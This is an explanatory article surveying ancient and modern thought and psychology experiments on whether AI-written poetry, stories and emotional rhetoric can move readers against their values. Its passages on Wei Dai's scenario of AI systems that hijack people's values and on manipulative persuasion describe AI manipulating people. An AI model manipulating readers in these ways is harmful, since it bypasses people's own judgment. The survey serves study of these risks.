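# Persuasion by AI-written poetry and rhetoric: whether it can move people to act against their values

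## The worry, and what it means to be moved against one's values

AI persuasion is the influence of AI-generated words, sounds or images on what people believe, feel or do. Most research on it concerns language models, AI systems that learn to write and converse from large amounts of text. People use these models to write letters and computer code, as well as poems, sermons, stories and political arguments. Some people fear that such writing could move readers more strongly than human writing does and lead them to act against their values.

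The worry combines two ideas. The first is that verse, story and emotional speech influence people in ways their reasoning cannot easily check. The second is that a machine able to argue well for anything would give that power to whoever runs it. The first idea is much older, and Greek writers of the fifth and fourth centuries BC had already worked out most of the positions people now take on it.

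### The Greek quarrel over poetry and speech

In his *Encomium on Helen*, which Kathleen Freeman translated in condensed form in 1948, Gorgias argues that Helen of Troy was blameless for leaving home with Paris, whether the gods willed it, Paris took her by force, he talked her into it, or she fell in love. The case of persuasion seems the weakest, since we usually think that a person who gives in to a speech has still made a choice. Gorgias answers that poetry, which he defines as speech in metre, makes its hearers shudder and weep over the fortunes of strangers as if these were their own. He compares the effect of words on the soul to that of drugs on the body. Just as some drugs end a disease and others end a life, a harmful kind of persuasion can "drug and bewitch the soul". He concludes that persuasion amounts to abduction and that the persuader did the wrong.

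Gorgias says speech has this power because people remember little of the past, see little of the present and cannot foresee the future, so they rely on opinion, which is unreliable. A hearer who knew more would be harder to bewitch. The argument also excuses too many people besides Helen, because if persuasion is force, nobody is responsible for anything that another person talked them into. Gorgias closes by calling the speech an amusement for himself, so it is unclear how far he believed it.

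Plato believed that poetry was dangerous because it damages character, whereas Gorgias had looked at its effect on a single act. In Book X of the *Republic*, Plato's chief accusation against the poets is that they corrupt "even the better sort" (Paul Shorey's 1930s translation). A decent man who loses a child holds back his grief. When he watches a hero wail and beat his breast in the theatre, the reasoning part of him relaxes its guard, because the sorrow belongs to someone else and there is no shame in pitying it. He counts the pleasure as clear gain, but indulging the emotion strengthens it, and he finds it harder to control when his own trouble comes. Plato extends this argument to laughter, sex and anger, and the only poetry he would admit into his city is hymns to the gods and praises of good men.

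Plato claims that the pleasure an audience takes in acted grief carries over into life, even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* points out, he does not suppose that they mistake the play for reality. He explains little of the psychology behind this. He also means an effect that builds up from childhood through repetition, so an experiment with a single poem would not test his claim. He admits that poetry charms him too. He invites its lovers to defend it in prose, and until someone succeeds, he proposes to recite his reasons against it while he listens, as a "counter-charm".

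Shorey names Aristotle's *Poetics* among the works that took up the invitation. The most relevant part of Aristotle's answer is in his *Rhetoric*, where he defines the emotions as the things through which "people come to differ about their judgments". *The Emotions' Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2010) traces a causal chain from speech to emotion to judgment, but concedes that Aristotle never says directly how the last step happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Aristotle's Rhetoric*, a hearer's emotions also change with what she takes to be the case, as when she believes that something threatens her. If so, we can ask whether a feeling fits the facts. Fear should improve a decision when the danger is real and spoil it when the danger is invented. Plato's remedy was to keep the feeling out, but Aristotle's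 account gives us a reason to check what the feeling is about.

### The same worry about machines

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect AI to change who holds persuasive power. A political campaign now needs money for advertising and volunteers to knock on doors to reach people individually. If companies sold persuasive AI as a service, money alone might be enough to reach a very large audience. If nobody sold it, groups with their own AI experts would have the advantage. Personal data would become more valuable, because a system could fit its message to each reader. If governments barred companies from the technology, the power might pass to states and criminals. These changes don't require AI to write better than the best human author, although models have since out-persuaded expert human persuaders in experiments.

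Their older examples show that powerful writing can move the public, though not always toward what its author wanted. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which contributed to the ban on the pesticide DDT, combined scientific research with a fictional town where everything had gone silent. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but the public demanded food safety standards instead.

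Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, described a starker possibility in a comment under Jessica Taylor's post *Autopoietic systems and difficulty of AGI alignment*. He imagined systems that take any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Nobody could then join a discussion without risking "their object-level values being hijacked". Object-level values are the particular things a person cares about, such as family or honesty, as opposed to the way she works out what to care about. Dai expected this because engineers can measure whether a text made someone believe something, so they can train a system to do it. Nobody knows how to measure whether the person was right to believe it, so a defence can't be trained in the same way. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, likewise calls persuasion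 a natural and profitable use of AI that is easy to train for.

Taylor was less sure that the defence needs deep philosophy. She compared such a system to a very big gun, destructive but without aims of its own, which people can hide from, restrict or fight. She also thought it hard to corrupt someone's values without damaging the rest of their thinking, so people who avoided such persuasion would end up more competent than those who did not. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quotes Dai's comment but expects something milder. In what he labels speculation, he predicts slow progress, improving defences and a decline in how well societies reason together, "but not a massive one". He also quotes Benquo, who wonders whether most people already live in Dai's world and cope by ignoring clever arguments and judging whether the speaker seems friendly. That defence probably works, but a person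 who uses it loses the good arguments along with the bad. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai's list of neglected AI risks, includes the manipulation of humans by AI, intentional or not.

Dai wrote about arguments, and Gorgias wrote about words that stir feelings. A persuader could ask a capable language model for a text that uses both.

### Persuasion, manipulation, attitude and value

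Persuasion means changing what someone believes, feels or does through communication, without force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes it as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, a possibility Gorgias denied. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making. Manipulation can bypass reason by working outside awareness, or run counter to reason by triggering a desire or emotion that the person notices but that pulls against her considered judgment. Deception, which instils a false belief, is only a special case of manipulation, since someone can manipulate another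 person's emotions without lying.

By these definitions, an emotional text is not necessarily manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues hold, much as Aristotle's account suggests, that good reasoning includes relevant emotional information. They also concede that the line between rational and manipulative persuasion is hard to draw in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) offers a test based on how people later see their change of belief. Someone persuaded by good reasons understands how her belief changed and endorses the new one, while someone who looks back and sees that she was manipulated feels "played". The test can't detect manipulation that the person never discovers.

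An attitude is how much someone favours or opposes something, and researchers usually measure it on a scale from 0 to 100. Burtell and Woodside use a narrower definition from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who defined an attitude as an inclination to approach or avoid something and an opinion as the answer a person gives to a question. By these definitions, much of what experimenters now call an attitude is an opinion. Burtell and Woodside think changes in attitude are more dangerous than changes in opinion, because attitudes are more closely tied to action.

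A value is a lasting view of what matters that a person would still endorse after reflection. Attitudes can change a lot while values stay the same. For example, a voter who cares about honest government may rate a candidate at 70 on Monday and at 40 on Friday, after news of a bribe.

### Four ways to act against one's values

Suppose a reader, Ana, has 900 euros set aside for rent. She cares about strangers in trouble, but more about keeping her children housed. She reads a poem about a family stranded on a roof in a flood and donates the 900 euros through a link beneath it. The poem could have led her to do this in quite different ways.

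She may have acted on a false belief. Perhaps the flood never happened, or a swindler runs the fund. Her values have not changed, and she applied them correctly to the facts as she understood them. If she learned the truth, she would want her money back. This is the easiest case to recognise as a wrong, and Gorgias's remark about ignorance applies to it directly.

Or everything in the poem was true, but it made one of her values so vivid that she forgot the others. She does care about stranded families, but while reading she did not think of the landlord or of where her children would sleep in May. We can check for this by asking her to consider both families' needs at once and seeing whether she would give the same sum. She might give 50 euros instead. She might also decide that the family on the roof needs the money more, in which case the poem has shown her something she had weighed too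 lightly, as Aristotle's account allows a speech to do.

In another version, Ana has the rent in mind and presses the button while thinking that she ought not to. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. A feeling overrides a judgment she still holds, without any deception or lapse of attention. El-Sayed and colleagues describe this kind of influence as running counter to reason. Weakness of will is also close to Plato's picture of the better part of the soul relaxing its guard.

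The last possibility is that Ana's values change. Over a year she reads dozens of such poems and comes to believe that it is wrong for anyone to keep money for rent while other people are drowning. She gives the 900 euros, loses the flat and has no regrets.

Most onlookers would want to call this the worst outcome, but it is hard to say why. The obvious standard for harm is what the person herself values, and Ana has done badly by her old values but well by her present ones. If we always judge by the old values, every change of values counts as harm, even when a reader loses a racial prejudice after reading a novel. If we judge by the new ones, a persuader does no harm as long as he changes the person's values completely. Relying on whether Ana feels manipulated fails too, because she does not.

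One way out is to judge how the change came about rather than its result. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome, and one can occur without the other. For example, someone may use good reasons to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal, and the child may turn out to be allergic to it. Many philosophers regard manipulation as wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong. So if the poems changed Ana by bypassing her ability to weigh reasons, a persuader has wronged her even if she is content.

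A commenter on Taylor's post suggested another standard. Dai's scenario, the commenter wrote, ran against "my preferences about how I should reflect", and an AI system that served those preferences would help to prevent it. Ana, for example, may be glad to let friends, experience or a good poem change her mind, and still object to a text that someone tested on thousands of readers until it worked on people like her. This seems the better answer, because she could still object after her other values had changed, unless the poems had also changed her views about reflection. Dai was not satisfied with it either. A system that protected her would have to tell correct arguments from merely convincing ones, which he thinks is a hard philosophical problem, and cutting off all outside contact would not help people who need to talk to others to find out what they value.

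### How an experiment measures persuasion

In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate a statement, such as "the government should take in more flood refugees", from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The researchers then randomly assign them to groups. One group either reads a persuasive text once, which researchers call a static message, or has a conversation with a model. A comparison group reads something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again.

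Suppose each group has 500 people. The average among readers of the persuasive text rises 9 points, from 40 to 49. The comparison group's average rises 2 points, from 41 to 43, perhaps because the first question made them think. The effect of the text is the difference between the two changes, 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points. Chance makes this figure uncertain. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/500), or about 1.6, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 10. An average effect of 7 points could also mean either that the text moved everyone by 7 or that it moved one reader in ten by 70 and the rest did not move.

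Researchers can count actions in the same way. If 60 of the 500 readers donate (12 per cent) and 45 of the 500 in the comparison group do (9 per cent), the effect is 3 percentage points. But the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 7, so the sample of 1,000 that was large enough to measure a change in attitude is too small to show whether the text led anyone to donate.

Neither number is enough to distinguish the four versions of Ana's story. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to correct any false claims and see whether the effect disappears, remind people of the competing value before they decide, ask them as they act whether they approve of what they are doing, and question them again months later.

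## How verse, story and emotion affect a reader's judgment

The poem in Ana's story could have affected her through its sound, the story it told or the feeling it stirred. Psychologists have mostly studied these separately, because a real poem combines them and testing the effect of rhyme means keeping the others constant. Many of the texts they use are therefore only a proverb or a single stanza, and they usually ask the reader for a rating a few seconds later.

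### Sound

Rhyme repeats the ends of words, metre repeats a pattern of stresses, alliteration repeats opening sounds, and many poems and speeches repeat whole sentence forms. Linguists call all such patterned repetition parallelism, and it is common well beyond poetry. *Parallelisms and deviations* (Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) mentions advertisements, political slogans, prayers and the way adults talk to babies.

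When a pattern repeats, a listener can predict part of what comes next, which makes the words easier to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. People notice the ease without noticing where it comes from, so they can mistake it for a quality of the text. It can make a sentence seem both beautiful and true. Schwarz (2023) describes it as one of the feelings that accompany thinking and that people use, under some conditions, as information when they judge. Clear print can also create this ease. *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama* (Tonković and Marković, 2025), a Croatian study of rhyme in proverbs, cites experiments in which people judged clearly printed statements truer than hard-to-read ones, and thought less of a food's taste when its label was hard to read.

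McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, tested whether rhyme affects judgments of truth. They took obscure rhyming sayings and made two unrhymed versions of each by replacing one of the rhyming words with a synonym. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks" and "What sobriety obscures, alcohol reveals". They kept the 30 sayings that all 20 students in a preliminary check found unfamiliar and unchanged in meaning. Sixty other students then rated 30 sayings each, ten of them rhymed, and nobody saw two versions of the same saying.

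Students rated how accurately sayings describe human behaviour on a scale from 1 to 9. The rhymed versions averaged 6.38 and the unrhymed ones 5.15 and 5.33. When asked afterwards whether rhyming sayings are more accurate, all 60 students said no, and many looked puzzled by the question.

A gap of more than a point on a nine-point scale is large for a change of one word. However, the students did not find the rhymed sayings easier to understand. The three versions scored 7.06, 6.83 and 7.11 for comprehensibility, and the differences were within chance. This is hard to explain by fluency, since one would expect sentences that are easier to process to seem easier to understand. Rhyme may make a sentence easier to hear without making its meaning easier to grasp, and people may be unable to report this kind of ease. In 1999 McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested a simpler explanation, that readers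 who have no good way to check a saying use its beauty as a rough guide to its truth. They named this rule of thumb after Keats's line that beauty is truth. A year later they attributed the effect to fluency.

Sayings are unusually susceptible to this effect because they are hard to check. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh ask what would make "Woes unite foes" true. It is unclear whether every kind of misery counts as a woe, or whether a ceasefire counts as uniting. A reader who tries to understand the sentence will probably think of a case that fits, such as two feuding brothers who meet to bury their mother, and nothing the reader knows contradicts the saying. A rhyme may then be enough to make it believable, but it would presumably have much less influence on a claim about the reader's own street.

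The original wording of a proverb may also be better than any paraphrase for reasons unrelated to rhyme, since people have had centuries to polish it. *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the follow-up by the same pair, addressed this objection. According to Tonković and Marković, it added sayings that had never rhymed, such as "Fools live poor to die rich", and changed a word in those too ("to die wealthy"). The rewording lowered the ratings only where it destroyed a rhyme.

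In the same study, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked some readers to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. The advantage of the rhymed versions shrank in this group, and according to Tonković and Marković it disappeared. This is encouraging because readers may need only a reminder to discount the sound.

The reminder worked less clearly when Tonković and Marković repeated the experiment in Croatian, with 153 people aged 18 to 25 and 50 little-known proverbs. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who got the ordinary instructions gave the rhymed proverbs 5.28 and the same proverbs without their rhyme 5.04. Proverbs that had never rhymed scored 4.96 in both wordings, so rhyme had an effect in Croatian too, though a much smaller one than in 1999. Other participants, who saw an extra sentence in bold asking them to attend only to the meaning, gave 5.19 and 5.10. Their gap was smaller,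 0.09 instead of 0.24, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant, and Tonković and Marković conclude that the effect survives the warning. A partly effective warning would fit the results about as well, since a sample of this size can't reliably detect a change in such a small effect.

Tonković and Marković also note that their warning was weaker than the American one, which explained that a sentence may sound poetic without being accurate, and vice versa. An experimenter read the American instructions aloud to psychology students in person, while the Croatian participants read theirs online and may have skimmed them.

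Antimetabole, another kind of parallelism, repeats words in reverse order, as in "all for one, one for all", and has even smaller effects. *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty* (Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reports four studies, with 797 people in total, that compared unfamiliar sayings of this form with paraphrases that broke the pattern. For example, "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice" became a sentence that ended "it's more critical to be kind". In the first study, the original sayings scored 6.28 for accuracy and the paraphrases 6.08 on a nine-point scale. In the second, the scores were 5.04 and 5.00 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 0.07 in the third study, which replaced half of each sentence instead of a word or two, and 0.14 in the fourth.

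In the fourth study, which took place in a laboratory, people answered about 11 per cent faster to the mirrored sayings, and this speed explained part of their higher ratings, as the fluency account predicts. Kara-Yakoubian (2022), in *Expressions such as “all for one, one for all” are perceived as more accurate*, also reports that most participants denied that poetic language is more accurate, even though they rated it higher.

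The oldest and smallest of these experiments therefore produced the largest gap. The comparison is rough, because the languages, sayings and patterns all differ, but many effects in psychology have also turned out smaller when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. Repetition has a stronger effect than rhyme, so a propagandist who only wants people to believe a sentence would probably do better to repeat it than to make it rhyme. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, a meta-analysis, found that people rate a statement as truer by about half a standard deviation when they see it a second time. The Croatian gap between rhymed and unrhymed proverbs is about 0.3 standard deviations.

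Rhyme has a clearer effect on enjoyment. Menninghaus and colleagues had 282 people read 96 German texts, divided equally among poems, humorous couplets and proverbs. They prepared four versions of each text: the original, one without the rhyme, one without the metre and one without either. In every version they counted parallelisms, which are repeated patterns such as rhyme, stress and grammatical form. One syllable can belong to several of these patterns, and in the original poems each syllable belonged to 5.92 on average, compared with 3.22 in the versions with neither rhyme nor metre. They also counted deviations from normal language, such as clipped words, odd word order and momentary paradoxes. Shakespeare's line "All days are nights to see till I see thee" has both parallelism and deviation, because it scans and rhymes but briefly puzzles the reader by saying that days are nights.

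Readers rated the texts on scales recoded to run from 0 to 6. An increase of one standard deviation in parallelism raised ratings of beauty and liking by 0.52 points and comprehensibility by 0.31. The same increase in deviation lowered beauty and liking by 0.38 and comprehensibility by 0.31. Rhyme accounted for most of the benefit of parallelism. Adding more parallelism helped less as a text accumulated it, and eventually stopped improving comprehensibility.

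The finding about deviation is less secure than the one about parallelism. Poets often bend words to keep the metre, so when the researchers removed the metre they usually removed the odd wording too. Once their analysis accounted for rhyme and metre, deviation no longer had a significant effect of its own. Readers also liked the original versions best, although these were the most deviant. They rated poems above couplets and proverbs on everything except comprehensibility, on which poems scored lowest. So fluency can't be the only reason people enjoy poetry. Menninghaus and colleagues suggest that part of the pleasure comes from resolving a difficulty.

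Enjoying a poem is different from feeling an emotion because of it. Obermeier, Menninghaus and colleagues (2013), in *Aesthetic and Emotional Effects of Meter and Rhyme in Poetry*, played recordings of 60 German stanzas to 17 listeners. An actor had read each stanza in eight versions, with or without rhyme, with or without metre, and in real German or invented words that sounded like German. Both rhyme and metre made listeners like a stanza more and respond to it more strongly. Only rhyme changed the emotion they said they felt, making it more positive, and this effect was larger when the words were invented. Obermeier and colleagues suggest that rhyme may influence feeling more when meaning does not interfere.

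Only seventeen people took part, and each sat through 480 stanzas over two sessions, so many probably worked out what the researchers were changing. The result also may not extend to full-length sad poems. Menninghaus and colleagues cite earlier work of their own in which rhyme and metre made sad poems seem sadder and joyful ones more joyful. This suggests that in full-length poems the sound strengthens whatever feeling the words already carry, rather than simply cheering people up, which would weaken a poem about a flood. Obermeier and colleagues also think that four lines may be too short for metre to have much effect on a listener.

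### Story

An argument states its conclusion, so a reader who dislikes it can look for the weak step, whereas a story describes what happens to someone and leaves the reader to draw any lesson. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that stories change beliefs by absorbing people. Absorbed readers picture the scenes, feel for the characters and stop noticing the room around them. Green and Brock measured this state, now called narrative transportation, with a questionnaire.

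In a story that Green and Brock gave to readers, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story doesn't argue for any policy, but readers who were more absorbed in it agreed more with beliefs it suggested, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom to go out in public. They also thought better of the sympathetic characters and, when asked to mark places where the story rang false, marked fewer. The proposed explanation is that people who are busy imagining events have little attention left for objections and little wish to interrupt themselves. Presenting the story as fact rather than fiction made hardly any difference, so a storyteller doesn't need to deceive anyone about whether the events happened.

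There is good evidence that absorption in a story is at least part of the reason readers come to hold the beliefs it suggests. In the last of their four experiments, which had 258 participants, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that kept them at a distance from the story, and those readers came away with weaker versions of the beliefs. The experiment addressed the possibility that people get absorbed more easily in stories they already agree with, in which case their beliefs would explain their absorption.

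Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, support a modest effect. Van Laer and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, found that more absorbed audiences have fewer critical thoughts and move further towards the beliefs and attitudes that a story favours. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives*, measured the effect of exposure to a story, whether or not it absorbed people. They found that exposure had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs, 0.19 with attitudes and 0.17 with intentions. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a correlation of 0.19 means a difference of about 10 points between people who were exposed to the story and people who were not. The correlation with behaviour was 0.23, but it is based on only five studies with fewer than 1,000 people in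 total, and researchers can most easily measure small acts that follow soon after the story.

Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments on health messages that compared personal stories with statistics. The statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while the stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Stories are therefore not simply more persuasive than facts, but their stronger effect on intentions is a concern for anyone worried about how people might be moved to act.

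Many stories fail to persuade because they don't absorb the reader. Others absorb readers but leave them with a lesson the author did not intend, as *The Jungle* did. A story can persuade without raising objections because it tends not to state its conclusion, but this also gives the author less control over what readers conclude.

### Being moved

People are moved by reunions, sacrifices and kindness that nobody owed them. The feeling is mostly pleasant even when it includes sadness, and its bodily signs are moist eyes, a lump in the throat, warmth in the chest, and chills, sometimes with goosebumps. Psychologists call chills caused by a work of art aesthetic chills.

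Poetry alone can cause chills. In *The emotional power of poetry*, Wassiliwizky and colleagues (2017) recorded listeners' bodily responses to recited poems, including goosebumps, and asked them about chills. The chills were intensely pleasurable, but they could coincide with bodily signs of negative emotion. Plato had noticed the same combination in theatre audiences, who enjoyed their own weeping. The chills also tended to come near the end of a line, a stanza or the whole poem, where a pattern closes. If the closing of the pattern helps cause them, sound and feeling work together in a way that experiments on single proverbs can't show.

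Being moved seems to make people more generous. In *Elevation Leads to Altruistic Behavior* (2010), Schnall, Roper and Fessler showed participants a television clip that was either about an act of moral goodness, neutral or funny, then asked them to help with a dull task. People who had seen the uplifting clip helped for about twice as long as the others. Unlike most studies of poetry and feeling, this one measured what people did. But the act was small, and the helpers would almost certainly have endorsed it on reflection, so the clip seems to have made them act on a value they already held.

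Grüning and Schubert (2022), in *Emotional Campaigning in Politics*, found that political advertisements that moved viewers or made them angry increased their motivation to support the candidate and the party. People who say they feel motivated do not always act on it, and an advertisement presumably moves voters more easily when it is for a side they already like.

Readers have some protection because they are moved mostly by loyalty, love and self-sacrifice, so a moving text tends to push them towards generosity and commitment. It would be hard to use these feelings to make a kind person cruel for the sake of cruelty. But a persuader can choose who receives the generosity. A swindler who writes about an invented flood needs only the reader's real compassion, and a recruiter for a violent group can write truthfully about its members' sacrifices. In both cases the reader would have to apply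 Aristotle's check and ask whether the feeling fits the facts, which is hard to do while in tears.

### Emotional wording and bad arguments

Gorgias believed that stirring words take away a hearer's power to judge. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) used text from language models to test a narrower version of this idea, that emotional wording makes it harder to notice a fallacy (an argument whose reasons don't support its conclusion).

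The study started with 200 fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five types: generalising from too few cases, attacking the person instead of the claim, appealing to popularity, mistaking one event for the cause of another, and arguing in a circle. For each argument, two models chosen at random from a group of four, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, each wrote two versions meant to stir an emotion while keeping the logic. The models could use emotionally loaded words, add a vivid picture or add a personal anecdote. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The emotional version has the reader imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room.

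Three people judged each of the 200 original and 800 rewritten arguments. The raters were native English speakers in the United States and Britain with some higher education. For each argument, they chose the type of fallacy or answered that there was none, named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

Raters called 91 per cent of the originals fallacious and 86 per cent of the emotional versions. Naming the right type of fallacy was harder. The F1 score for this task, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.563 for the originals to about 0.48 on average for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. People did worse with every combination of model and technique. Loaded words lowered scores the most for three of the four models. Chen and colleagues think this is because an added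 anecdote leaves the original argument easy to see, while loaded words spread through the sentence and obscure it.

People who recognised the fallacies less often were hardly more persuaded by them. The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average, and the mean rating across all arguments was 1.67 out of 5. Arguments with loaded words, the technique that confused people most, scored slightly below the originals. Personal anecdotes were the most convincing, by a small margin. So a reader can reject an argument without being able to say what is wrong with it.

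The emotion readers reported seemed to matter more than the one the model intended. Raters reported some emotion in only about half of their judgments, and in an earlier check people disagreed with the models' intended emotion 74 per cent of the time. Raters' F1 score was 0.437 when they felt nothing in particular, 0.283 when they felt fear and 0.337 when they felt sadness. It was 0.528 when they felt enjoyment, though the difference from the neutral state could be due to chance. Raters also found arguments more convincing when they felt any of these three emotions. Chen and colleagues infer that enjoyment may make bad arguments more persuasive by leaving people alert but well disposed, while fear and sadness may do so by weakening their scrutiny.

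But the study did not control what raters felt, so this part shows only that the feelings occurred together with worse detection. An argument about illness, for example, may both frighten people and contain a fallacy that is harder to spot. The main comparison also included no sound arguments, so a rater who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly on whether an argument was fallacious. The fall from 91 to 86 per cent might therefore show that emotional wording makes people less suspicious in general, rather than less able to tell good arguments from bad. In the earlier check, the models had kept the original reasoning in only 89 per cent of the rewritten arguments, so some raters who gave the "wrong" answer may have been judging a different argument.

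Even so, the effect is in the direction one would expect if emotion competes with analysis, and a persuader using a newer model could probably evoke the intended feeling more often than these models did. The experiment makes it plausible that a model's emotional wording can keep some readers from noticing a flaw in an argument, but it provides very little evidence that the wording makes them accept the conclusion.

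### From a rating to a changed value or act

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh deliberately left statements of value out of their material because they thought people might hesitate to call them accurate or inaccurate. The sayings they used describe how people behave or give advice about it. A student who rates "Great spenders are bad lenders" one point more accurate because it rhymes has not decided that thrift matters more than pleasure, and she might spend freely that evening. Nobody in the rhyme experiments held a conviction that the verse opposed or had to act on what they read, though people often cite the experiments to show that verse can sway us.

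McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's example of rhyme outside the laboratory is O. J. Simpson's murder trial, in which the defence lawyer Johnnie Cochran told the jury that if the gloves didn't fit, they must acquit. The researchers point out that this was bad reasoning, because the jury had to consider all the evidence. The jurors did acquit, but they had also heard months of testimony and had their own views of the police, so we can't know whether the rhyme affected the verdict.

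The other measurements don't capture what happened to Ana either. She might call the poem about the flood beautiful, get goosebumps at the last line, believe every word and still keep the rent money. To give it away, she would also have to see the gift as hers to make now, and either forget the rent or decide not to pay it. High ratings for beauty, truth or feeling are no evidence that a reader has taken or will take those further steps.

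## How readers rate poems and stories written by models

People wrote almost all the poems and stories whose effects psychologists have measured. To find out whether models can write as well, researchers usually show readers texts by both without saying which is which. The results support three easily confused claims to different degrees. There is good evidence that ordinary readers can't tell a model's short texts from a person's, fairly good evidence that readers prefer the model's work, and very little evidence that it moves them more deeply.

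### Poems in the style of famous poets

Porter and Machery (2024) ran the best-known test, in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They chose five fairly short, lesser-known poems by each of ten English-language poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. Then they asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short poems in the style of each poet. According to Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, they used the first five poems it produced, regardless of quality.

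In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a single poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. According to the press release in Scimex's *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?*, the five poems that readers were least likely to attribute to a person were all by real poets.

In the other experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm, originality and how moving the poem was. Porter and Machery told some of them who had supposedly written the poems and told a third nothing about authorship. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the 230 people who were told nothing gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for overall quality, and the human poems 4.18.

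That large gap rests on only five poems of each kind. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the AI poems imitated five other poets, so the study did not compare any poet's work with an imitation of that poet. One or two unusually difficult human poems could account for much of the difference. Davis also thinks the choice of poets mattered, because few of the ten wrote for a mass audience. He expects that readers would have liked Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more.

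Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems are easier to understand. When readers in the guessing experiment explained their answers, they wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the AI ones. About 90 per cent of these readers read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds did not know their assigned poet at all. Porter and Machery argue that, for such readers, the AI poems are "better at unambiguously communicating an image, a mood, an emotion, or a theme".

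This fits the idea that people mistake ease of processing for quality, although Menninghaus and colleagues found that readers can also enjoy poems that are hard to understand. Perhaps readers enjoy a difficulty only when they can resolve it, and Porter and Machery's readers often could not.

Lay readers' taste for plain verse is also older than ChatGPT. In *PoeLM*, a 2022 paper on an earlier poetry-writing system, human judges ranked amateurs' poems above those of renowned poets nearly half the time, which the paper attributes to the judges being amateurs themselves. The system's own poems beat the renowned poets' in 37 per cent of comparisons. Davis gives an example from the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards asked his students to criticise 13 unsigned poems. According to George Orwell, they praised a piece of "spurious bombast" by the popular poet Alfred Noyes and were cold towards a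 sonnet by John Donne. Porter and Machery's result therefore depends on who was reading as well as on what the model could write.

Davis accepts their explanation and still thinks the AI poems are terrible. He finds almost no original thoughts, metaphors or phrases in the fifty. In one imitation of Allen Ginsberg, art is a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope". One imitation of Chaucer is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. The imitations share something of each poet's mood but almost nothing of the style, as if an untalented poet had read a one-sentence summary of the work. Davis concedes that preferring a cheery, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable, and that preference would be enough for someone using poems to persuade.

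### Whether readers can tell

Readers who saw no difference between human and AI poems would get about half the answers right, so an accuracy reliably below 50 per cent means they noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery suggest that their readers mistook the complexity of human poems for machine incoherence, and assumed that any poem they could follow and enjoy was written by a person.

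Davis found that nearly all the AI poems had regular metre and four-line stanzas with simple rhyme schemes. He tried a crude rule that attributed a poem to ChatGPT if it was a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule was right about 88 per cent of the time for both AI and human poems. Davis expects that people who first saw five labelled examples of each kind would score very high at telling them apart, though he did not test this.

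Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, ran a similar experiment in Czech, which makes up very little of models' training data. They cut existing poems at a natural break, gave GPT-4.5 the first part and asked it for one more stanza. They compared this stanza with the one the poet had written next. Each of the 126 readers saw 16 stanzas, never both versions of the same one. Half the source poems were nonsense verse, and the rest were recent poems from a literary magazine, mostly in free verse.

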